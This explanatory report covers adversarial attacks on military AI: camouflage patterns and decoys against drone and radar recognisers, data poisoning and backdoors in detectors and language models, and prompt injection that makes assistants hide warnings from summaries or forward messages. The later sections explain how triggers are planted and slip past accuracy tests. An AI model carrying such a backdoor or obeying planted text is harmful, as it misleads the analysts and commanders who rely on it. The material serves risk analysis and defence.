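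Weather reduced the effect only moderately in digital tests. Woo and Lee placed patterns around cars in aerial images, and the best pattern cut the detector's confidence by about 86 per cent. After they added artificial snow, rain, fog and changes of light to the images, the same pattern still cut it by 78 per cent. Including the weather when designing the patterns unexpectedly made the attack weaker. They attribute this to the pattern having to suit too many different appearances at once.

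A thermal camera is a different problem, because it records the heat that objects give off and not the light they reflect. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce the fine textures on which attacks in visible light depend. *AdvDyn* (2026) adds that the edges of a thermal pattern blur and its temperature drifts. Its proposed solution starts from the physics of heat radiation:

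radiated power per unit of area = *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

*T* is the temperature, *σ* is a constant, and *ε* is the emissivity, or how readily a surface radiates. Some materials change their emissivity when a voltage is applied, so a panel made of them could show a changing pattern to a thermal camera without heating or cooling. Making such a panel is much harder than printing a sticker. One reason to combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one is that an enemy then needs something that fools both.

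### What the tests found

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested their patterns outdoors in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They fixed printed patches to three cars, or laid strips of the pattern around them, and filmed them from about the height of a ten-storey building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's average confidence fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the placement. In computer tests, the strips around the car had worked better than a patch on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better, probably because it moves with the car and small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect.

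This is good evidence that a printed pattern can still work on a full-sized car, but the numbers are less impressive than they look. A detector whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6 still reports the car if the threshold is 0.5. Some of the drop may also come from covering the roof, since random patterns cut confidence by 29 per cent in one digital test and 51 per cent in another. The researchers did not test random patterns outdoors, so it is unclear how much of the outdoor effect was due to the design.

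Woo and Lee's 2026 paper repeats the outdoor figures from the 2021 work and credits them to it, so it is not a second field test. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless cite it as independent evidence that attacks weaken outdoors.

In a simulation, Shrestha and colleagues compared their decals with ordinary ones of the same size, to account for the effect of covering part of the vehicle. Their decals made four detectors miss 3 to 7 per cent of vehicles, and the ordinary decals made them miss 1 to 5 per cent. The specially designed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Many published success rates for attacks on detectors lack such a comparison, so they may be too high.

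The team also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated altitudes. None of 21 attempts succeeded. The only success in the whole session was a closer shot, outside the simulated range. Zero out of 21 is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The highest success rate that is still compatible with it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is:

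1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13%

The simulation had predicted about 12 per cent, so the photographs neither confirm nor refute it. The researchers warn against applying the limit to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

Tests on scale models are common in this field. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes "real-world tests" that used 1:24 models of an Audi. Such models can reproduce the geometry of a scene, but not haze, aircraft vibration or mud on the paintwork.

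The radar results are more dramatic but come entirely from simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite receives, and works at night and through cloud. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, point out that people find these images hard to read. Users therefore rely more on software, and attackers can be less subtle. The researchers used a public collection of radar images of military vehicles and a model that classified 99.6 per cent of its test images correctly. They calculated how a few metal reflectors on and around each vehicle would alter the images, and searched for an arrangement that would fool the model from directions the attacker did not know in advance.

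The model mislabelled 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously got right when the reflectors were in the best arrangements, compared with 7.4 per cent when they were arranged at random. As in the linear example, the design of the change matters far more than its size. But Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated an attack of this kind with a real radar. Rough ground and errors in placing the reflectors would probably lower the attack's success rate.

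The most convincing physical test of the past two years targeted tracking software. Many camera drones follow a person by keeping the box that the software draws around that person the same size in the picture. If the box shrinks, the software infers that the person is moving away, and the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an umbrella printed with patterns that made the software shrink the box onto part of the umbrella. As the drone approached, the camera picked up more detail and the box shrank further. Distance weakens a roof decal, but here the first error brought the camera closer, which strengthened the attack.

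The main experiment used seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, a person carried the drone forward as the box size required. The two umbrellas designed for this gradual approach brought it within half a metre every time, while simpler patterns never did. The paper also reports perfect results for luring the drone to within nine metres, the range of a net gun, but some trials started closer than that. The researchers then tested three consumer drones in flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and the demonstrations ended with the drones captured or crashed. The attack therefore worked on finished products, though at a range of about 20 metres and on drones that were not built for war.

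None of this establishes how well the attacks would work in battle. Because of that gap, DARPA started *SABER*, a programme to build a red team that would attack the Pentagon's own battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. In an undated description, DARPA says researchers usually test attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and calls the operational risks "largely unknown".

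### How much the attacker has to know

The fast gradient sign method needs the model's gradient, and computing it directly requires the model's weights. Most of the experiments above gave the attacker this full access. Woo and Lee justify the assumption as a way to find the upper limit of the detector's vulnerability, which is reasonable as long as the result isn't taken as a prediction of how well real attacks would work.

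An attacker who can use the model but not see inside it can submit a picture, change it slightly, submit it again and keep the changes that lower the model's confidence score. This may take thousands of attempts. The method is better suited to attacking a public online service than a military drone, whose operators do not send the enemy its confidence scores.

The remaining option is to build or download a similar model, design the attack on that, and hope it also works on the real recogniser. Researchers call this transfer. Attacks often transfer because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. In the radar simulation, arrangements designed on one model fooled a second in 76.9 per cent of cases, a higher rate than on the first. Attacks designed on most of the other models transferred less well, and one of the five models was consistently harder to fool than the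 rest.

The umbrella patterns worked poorly against tracking models they were not designed for. On a demanding measure of how far the box shrank, the strongest version had an average success rate of 53.6 per cent against the models for which Xie and colleagues had designed it, and 4.0 per cent against others. A simpler version, part of which resembled a standing person, reached 13.1 per cent against those other models, perhaps because most person trackers respond to the shape of a person. An enemy who doesn't know which model is in use would therefore do better with the simpler version, although it is weaker against a known model.

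The same pattern can also have very different effects on different models. With the effect of an ordinary decal subtracted, the printable decal made one segmentation model lose about 60 per cent of the vehicles and another fewer than 2 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues had not used the first model in designing the decal. An attacker without access to the target model cannot reliably know beforehand which result to expect, so relying on a decal to protect a vehicle is risky.

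Secrecy therefore helps the defender, but armies may find it hard to maintain. Developers often start from a public model and adapt it with their own pictures, as Stein and colleagues did, so an enemy can start from the same model. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy the same drone and extract its software. Armies also collect enemy munitions that fail to explode, and a munition that recognises targets by itself has to carry a copy of its model.

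## Has anyone fooled AI-guided weapons in war?

There is no public proof that anyone has fooled an AI-guided weapon in war. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russian forces have painted stripes on trucks, laid tyres on bombers and drawn aircraft on the ground, apparently to mislead the vision software in drones and missiles. Neither side has published how often a weapon missed as a result. The clearest recorded failure seems to have been an accident. According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, footage published in January 2024 shows a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off and hitting a pile of debris. The institute lists this among the glitches of the Lancet's lock-on mode and mentions no Ukrainian trick.

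### What the Hornet does and what its operator does

The stripes are probably a response to the Hornet, a small American fixed-wing drone that Ukraine flies into trucks far behind the Russian lines. It costs about $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The manufacturer publishes no specifications, so most technical details come from Russian examinations of wreckage, which Shumlianskyi (2026) compiled in *American Hornet* for a Ukrainian military news site. The drone weighs about 15 kilograms at take-off and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms.

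The basic version has a range of 50 kilometres. An officer of the First Corps Azov told Altman that Ukrainian units modify the engines and add satellite links, and that the converted drones now reach up to 250 kilometres (*Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, 2026). Analysts counted 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

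A unit sends the drone to search a stretch of road. A target recogniser examines the video and marks vehicles on the operator's screen by type. The operator chooses one, and the drone locks onto it, usually from 300 to 500 metres away, and dives. From then on it needs no radio link, so a jammer on the vehicle has little effect. At its top diving speed of 200 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in five to nine seconds. Some of these automatic dives have missed because the software did not allow for small obstacles.

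The recogniser and the lock-on software have different weaknesses, because only the recogniser has to identify an object as a military truck. The lock-on software just has to follow whatever the operator chose, whether or not anything in the training data resembled it.

The Azov officer said the Hornet can also recognise and attack a target without the operator, but that his unit's policy is for a person to decide. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that backs military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike. Outsiders cannot check either statement.

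### How much autonomy there is

Claims about autonomous drones in this war have often been exaggerated. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Many so-called AI drones stored an image of a target that a person had selected and then followed that target, but could not tell one kind of target from another. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such software for almost two years called it "raw". He said the cameras on small piloted attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. Both armies put more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a decades-old idea that defeats jamming without AI.

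The institute reported one possible exception, a Russian drone that flew in groups of up to six. It reportedly chose its own targets and needed no approval to strike, and Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test configurations.

The institute's assessment is now partly out of date. The Hornet's recogniser suggests targets by itself, and Ukraine uses the drone routinely. Russia's Z-16E reconnaissance drone, which finds targets for the Lancet, now detects and tracks them automatically, according to Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026). But people still make most of the decisions. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) noted that remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield.

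Performance figures are scarce here too. Ruzic cites a Russian claim that Lancets hit 77.7 per cent of their targets up to mid-2024. The claim comes from the side that makes the weapon and does not separate hits by the operator from hits by the software, so it cannot show how well the lock-on mode works, let alone how well it works against camouflage.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. Both cover almost the whole vehicle, including the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" camouflage that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course.

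The paint might work because the recogniser's training images included few such trucks, or none. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that it pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they look unlike the training examples. If that lowers the recogniser's confidence below the threshold, the truck no longer appears as a suggestion on the operator's screen. The pattern is also large and coarse, so it should stay visible at distances where a two-metre decal with fine detail blurs into a few pixels.

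An army that tries to protect civilians may be easier to fool by repainting vehicles. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, pointed out that a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. The Hornet searches for targets on roads that soldiers share with civilians. If its developers define "military truck" narrowly to protect those civilians, a change of paint is more likely to keep the system from recognizing a real military truck.

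There are also good reasons to expect the paint to fail:

- **People can see it.** A striped truck is far more conspicuous to an operator than a green one. Newdick thinks the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a camera.
- **It may not change the heat image.** Newdick expects infrared cameras to have less trouble with the stripes, especially at longer wavelengths. An expert whose comments to France 24 appear in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the outcome depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature.
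- **It identifies the owner.** Nothing else on these roads looks like a zebra-striped lorry, so developers could teach a drone to hunt the stripes.

The point about heat matters less for the Hornet than for other drones. The wreckage contained two daytime cameras. Russian reports of a thermal camera began in early spring 2026 and describe it as experimental. The stripes would also stop being a reliable sign of a military truck if someone painted them on a civilian one.

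Human eyesight is probably the biggest obstacle. An operator who watches one video feed will notice the stripes, but one who supervises several drones at once, as the Hornet's software may allow, has to rely more on the recogniser's suggestions and could miss a truck that it does not mark. The paint would therefore become more useful as armies give each operator more drones.

### What is known of the effect

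No measured hit rates for striped and plain trucks are public. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave no figures. His statement could be true even if the paint fools the recogniser, because his operators can find the trucks themselves. The Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but he said this less than two weeks after the first reports of the paint.

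Armies publish videos of their hits, which could show that striped paint sometimes fails but not how often it works. A fair test would compare striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. If the paint halved the risk of a hit on each trip, from 10 to 5 per cent, analysts would need to observe about 430 trips by each kind of truck to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Russian army might be able to collect such data from its own convoys, but it has published none.

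### Tyres and painted aircraft

Russia tried something similar with its bombers in 2023. Satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 aircraft at the Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres could confuse missiles that compare the view from a nose camera with stored images of the target, but said nobody knew how well this worked. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour.

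In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a talk about AI that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as American confirmation of why Russia uses the tyres. The remark is good evidence that the trick can work on some models, but Moore did not mention any weapon that had missed.

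Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on several air bases in June 2025, partly tested whether tyres placed on aircraft can fool AI-guided weapons. Ukraine's security service released video of drones flying over and under Russian aircraft, some with tyres on top. Burrows (2025), in *Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases is lesson for West*, reports that satellite photographs showed seven destroyed bombers at one base alone. The tyres evidently did not stop the attack. But operators flew the drones part of the way, and the service said that AI took over along a planned route if the signal failed. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the developers had trained the software on old Russian planes in museums to teach it where the aircraft were weakest. Nobody has said whether the software or a person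 guided the drones that reached the aircraft with tyres, so the attack is weak evidence on whether tyres fool recognition software.

Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Unlike the tyres, which are meant to hide real aircraft, the outlines are meant to create false targets. Justin Bronk, an airpower expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), thought they were probably meant to fool drones with simple cameras that look for aircraft shapes. A flat outline would hardly fool a person with a clear view, and no public report shows that one has attracted a drone.

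### Decoys that deceive radar and people

Russia's decoy drones have had a much clearer effect, but mostly on radar and on people. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that returns a strong radar echo and makes a small, cheap drone look like an armed Shahed. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said each drone was "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A soldier who shoots them down said he learned only afterwards whether he had hit a decoy or an armed drone.

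The radar correctly measures a strong echo, but the crew cannot tell what produced it. No trained model has to make a mistake, so this is not an evasion attack. Sometimes the deception targets people directly, with no sensor to deceive. In January 2025 Édouard Maurin, who was serving in a Ukrainian command post, faked a radio call from a trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check, so the Ukrainians knew who held the trench.

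Defenders could use AI to tell decoy drones from real ones. An analyst quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks software might eventually distinguish decoys by their size, engine noise and flight path. Decoy makers would then have to imitate those features too. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) recommends designing deception to mislead automated classifiers as well as commanders. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples of a decoy to recognise it.

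By October 2025 Russia was also using Gerberas with cameras and radio control to pursue moving targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A defender who correctly identifies a Gerbera therefore cannot assume that it is harmless.

### What a decoy costs the defender

Maurin says these decoys cost under $10,000. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The table is based on one shot at a $10,000 decoy and uses $500,000 and $3 million as example missile prices.

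| Interceptor | Price | Defender's cost per dollar of decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Sting drone | $2,500 | $0.25 |
| Cheaper missile | $500,000 | $50 |
| Expensive missile | $3 million | $300 |

The decoy costs the attacker much less than the defender spends if it uses missiles to shoot it down, but more than the defender spends if it uses Stings, unless it needs more than four of them.

The same prices show how much a classifier could save. Suppose Russia sends 50 decoys and 50 armed drones, which the Associated Press priced at about $50,000 each. The wave costs Russia $3 million. Shooting all 100 down with $500,000 missiles costs $50 million, and software that picked out every decoy would save half of that. If the defender instead uses Stings and needs two for each drone, the defence costs $500,000 and perfect sorting would save only $250,000. An armed Shahed usually carries 50 kilograms of explosives,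 so letting one through by mistake could easily cost more than the sorting saves. With cheap interceptors, it is reasonable to shoot at everything, which leaves the enemy no classifier to fool.

### New paint, new pictures, new model

Camouflage against an image-recognition model works until the other side retrains the model. Someone has to notice the new pattern, and developers then have to collect and label pictures of it, retrain the model, check that it still recognises everything else and load it onto the drones. By then the enemy may have changed the pattern. Humphreys estimates that retraining for dazzle paint would take thousands of images. Moore warned in 2024 that if an army needs six months to train its model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

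Noticing the change can be the slowest step, because the recogniser gives no alert when it misses a vehicle. The stripes were easy to notice, and pictures of them were on social media within days. A less obvious change, such as a new tarpaulin, might reduce detections for weeks before anyone worked out why.

Collecting pictures is easier for an army that films constantly. A ten-minute video at 25 frames a second contains 15,000 frames, though most are nearly identical and show only a few trucks. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes Ukraine's defence minister as describing millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Allies can now train drone software on constantly updated sets of this material, as Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) also reported. Developers can add artificial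 images, though Newdick doubts whether they could prepare for an endless variety of patterns. They may not need to cover every pattern, because plain black bars in the training images were enough to help the detector that Stein and colleagues tested.

Russia can repaint a truck in a day but has to repeat the work on every truck, whereas Ukraine can load a retrained model onto every drone. Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Without the model to test patterns on, they have to choose patterns partly by guesswork, based on which painted trucks come back.

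An army's organisation may affect the pace of adaptation more than its algorithms do. Moore wanted soldiers to label new pictures themselves and send them to be used for retraining, without waiting for a distant development team. The Azov officer said that everything about a drone can change within three months, and that every unit needs its own workshop to keep up. Ruzic reports that the Lancet's manufacturer responds to operators' problems within weeks. Both timescales cover changes to whole drones, including radios and warheads. Nobody has published how long it takes to retrain the Hornet's recogniser, and Brave1 would tell RFE/RL only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting.

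## Can an enemy corrupt what a system learns from or reads?

Armies that keep retraining their image-recognition systems need a steady supply of new pictures. An enemy may be able to tamper with some of these pictures, an attack called data poisoning. An enemy can also target language models during use, because much of the text they read for an army, such as intercepted messages, comes from the enemy. Researchers have carried out both kinds of attack in experiments, but no attack of either kind on a military system has been publicly documented.

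### How a backdoor forms

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker wants an image-recognition model to mistake military trucks for civilian ones. The attacker adds a yellow square, the trigger, to some training pictures of military trucks and changes their labels to "civilian truck". Training adjusts the model's weights to fit all the labels. Because most military trucks still have the right label, the model cannot fit the altered pictures by changing how it treats trucks in general, but it can do so by giving the square a large weight. If the attacker later paints yellow squares on real military trucks, the model may classify them as civilian.

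A simplified score for "military" shows why an ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor:

*s* = *v* + *w* × *t*

Here *v* is the part of the score that comes from the vehicle's appearance, *t* is 1 if the square is in the picture and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the weight of the square. For a truck with *v* = 3 and a backdoor with *w* = −5, adding the square lowers the score from 3 to −2 and the confidence from 95 to 12 per cent. If the test pictures contain no yellow squares, *t* is always 0, so the model with the backdoor gets the same test results as a clean one. Testers who take their pictures from the same poisoned collection will do even worse, because the backdoor's errors will match the false labels and be counted as correct.

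The attacker also chooses the trigger pattern. It can in principle be a large, plain shape, whereas evasion attacks often depend on fine detail that a distant camera blurs.

### A test on military vehicles

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to plant a backdoor in a military object detector. Large military datasets are rarely public, so they made their own from 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks found online.

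The researchers used a modified version of BadDet, an existing backdoor attack on object detectors. It adds a small square patch to a picture and changes the labels of the objects in it to a class the attacker has chosen, in this case "military truck". An enemy could use such a backdoor to make a detector mistake a civilian car for a target. They chose BadDet partly because an enemy could fix a real patch to a vehicle or building without access to the camera.

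The table shows results for the newer of two detectors at nine patch sizes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or mislabels them.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | F1 score on clean pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | – |
| 20% | 88–92 | 5–10% |
| 30% | 80–86 | 17–39% |
| 40% | 65–77 | 37–50% |

The attack needed so many false labels that anyone who tested the detector on correctly labelled pictures would have noticed its score fall from 95 to 70. The highest success rate in the study, 52 per cent on the older detector, came with a similar fall. The detectors also mislabelled many objects as military trucks when there was no patch, often at least as frequently as when there was one. Much of the apparent success may therefore have come from the false labels rather than the patch.

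The researchers' detection program, AutoDetect, checks pictures for patches before anyone trains a system on them. Like some of the software that searches satellite images for anomalies, it uses an autoencoder, in this case one trained on ordinary photographs. The program measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds each small square of a picture, and flags the picture if its worst square is unusually bad compared with those in clean pictures. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the military set, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. Its false alarms matter less than those in a target list, because discarding a clean picture does little harm.

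AutoDetect works best on patches about as large as the squares it measures. With 25-pixel squares, it did no better than chance against 10-pixel patches in a test on ordinary photographs. When Liezenga and colleagues poisoned 30 per cent of the pictures in their own attack on the newer detector, a 10-pixel patch gave the best result, although they doubt that such small patches can poison a model.

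### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is. Poisoning could therefore threaten even models that learn from billions of documents, where corrupting a fifth of the data would be impractical. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

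With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100 documents the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or pieces of words, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Learning from over 20 times as much clean text as the smaller models did not protect the larger ones. An attacker would have many places in public text to plant 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27 per cent of one common training set.

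This result is easier to reconcile with the Dutch one if we compare the number of poisoned examples instead of the percentage. BadDet also needed hundreds of poisoned pictures, since 20 per cent of 1,456 is 291. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for object detectors too, a few hundred pictures might be enough to poison a collection of a million, and they would do much less damage to ordinary accuracy. Testing that would take a far larger military dataset than the Dutch team had.

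The 250-document attack is also very simple. It makes a model produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. A backdoor that omitted one military unit from every summary would be far more useful to an enemy, but the experiment does not show how many documents that would take. Developers also train a language model further before they release it, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

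### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that such lists can pass a habit from one copy of a model to another. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without that instruction. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

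They found the same effect in a simple image classifier. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier misread other digits as 7 in 9.8 per cent of tests. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 per cent.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression:

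behaviour = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training determines only that their weights, *a* and *b*, sum to 1. Training usually favours small weights, so it attributes most of the behaviour to the task, and the trigger does little by itself. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so adding them pushes *a* towards 0 and *b* towards 1, and the trigger can then produce the behaviour on its own.

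An army could therefore test a supplier's pictures by training a model on them alone, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a working backdoor by adding its own vetted pictures. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, as an army's own pictures of the same vehicles probably would. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and nobody has shown it in a military model.

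Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference when they adapted a finished model. For every poisoned request with the trigger, their training sets always included one harmful request without it, which may have supplied the contrast between triggered and untriggered requests from the start.

### Who could get at the data

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that an enemy can influence a classified model without breaking into a classified network. Corrupting a public dataset or model that many developers reuse may be enough.

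The easiest way to corrupt training data is to post pictures or text online and wait for a developer to collect them. But an attacker who does this cannot choose the labels, and BadDet depends on false labels. Subtler attacks that alter only the pictures have worked on models that classify whole images, but according to Liezenga and colleagues, the methods for object detectors are still underdeveloped.

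People who label training data can change the labels directly. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy training data from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web pages. A labelling firm would be a good place to plant a backdoor in a target recogniser, especially if its staff label thousands of vehicle pictures a day and nobody checks their work.

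Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, could already contain a backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues say it is sometimes impossible to build a military detector without pretrained models or public datasets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that tampered models could behave normally in tests but recommend attacks on allied forces when a trigger appears. They add that, according to some research, such behaviour can survive standard safety measures.

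Captured equipment is more useful for testing an attack than for poisoning a model. An enemy can use a captured drone to check whether a trigger works, but changing the model on that drone does not change the copies on other drones. An enemy can also influence training data collected on the battlefield, because it decides what its vehicles look like when drones film them. If every truck of one type carried the same white mark for a year, the recogniser might learn to rely on the mark, which the enemy could then remove before an offensive. This is speculative, and the mark would make the trucks easier to find in the meantime.

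### Do commercial models make this worse?

In *Mind the Gap*, a paper for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, give enemies more ways into military systems. These models learn from vast amounts of web text and from ratings by many workers. Nobody can trace all of this material or everyone who handled it, although military and safety-critical systems normally require a record of both. The institute's article *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense* notes that some companies offer models to the military that have already been trained on commercial data, rather than purely on military data.

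Some reply that armies run these models on classified networks and add data they have vetted. Liezenga and colleagues partly agree. They think strict security makes it unlikely that an enemy could insert noise directly into a military system's images, and they expect thorough testing to expose a model that fails on a whole class of objects.

This protects well against tampering after delivery but much less well against a backdoor already in the model on arrival. A classified network does not keep out the backdoor's trigger either, since an enemy can paint it on a truck or put it in a message that the army will intercept. The attacker's main difficulty is planning, because someone who poisons public text has to guess, perhaps years ahead, which documents a developer will use and what an army will later ask the model to do.

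Training a model only on military data would stop enemies from corrupting it through commercial sources. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest exploring this, but concede that such a model would still make mistakes and that outsiders could still extract information from its answers. Few armies are likely to have enough text of their own to train a capable model.

### How planted text can change an intelligence report

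A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one sequence of text. Developers train it to follow only the request, but it sometimes follows instructions in the material as well. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in the material. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for the recipient's internal messages. An assistant that was asked only to summarise the inbox may forward them.

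Airwars' fictional strike shows where such text could enter the kill chain. Software intercepts a phone message and translates it, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure. The duty translator is unavailable, and the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence before the system writes an intelligence report for the commander. An enemy could hide an instruction in the original message to change the translation or keep a place name out of the report.

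The most dangerous result may be an omission. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a planted email made an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looked normal to the user. A missing warning in an intelligence report would be just as hard to notice, because the analyst would have no reason to look for it.

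An enemy can also write a false message with no hidden instruction. The model translates it correctly, but the report is still wrong. Armies have long deceived each other this way, as with the faked radio call in Ukraine, and the mistake is trusting the source. Software makes the deception easier to repeat, because it can scan every message while few people read the originals. If an enemy learned that "launching soon" sets off an alarm, it could send those words from many phones to waste analysts' time, or from a phone near a clinic to try to provoke a strike on the clinic.

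False information is more convincing when several sources agree. The decision support system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and social media posts. An enemy can fake all three by staging conversations, writing posts and placing decoys where the satellite will photograph them. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise one contractor for advertising software that writes targeting reports from open sources, which are full of misinformation and deliberate deception.

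Agents, language models that plan and carry out several steps themselves, could give a planted message more influence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes an agent that compares a drone's view of four vehicles with a patrol report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted request for fuel. If the numbers disagree, the agent may send another sensor to look. An enemy who planted the fuel request could draw that sensor away from the real convoy before anyone had read a report. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon foresees agents in work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have progressed.

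An agent can be attacked through what it reads even when its task is security. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute published an attack in which coding agents, asked to check software for security holes, ran the attacker's code on the user's machine.

### How often prompt injection works

Attack success rates vary widely between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested whether planted text could alter the technical compliance documents that language models wrote, one of the closest published parallels to an intelligence report. On average, the planted text worked 10.7 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 56 per cent on the older GPT-4o, and 84 to 90 per cent on three small open-weight models. These three models are also old, but an army that wants to run everything on its own modest hardware may have to choose something similar. Across the models in *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents,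 15 to 20 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on how the researchers judged success.

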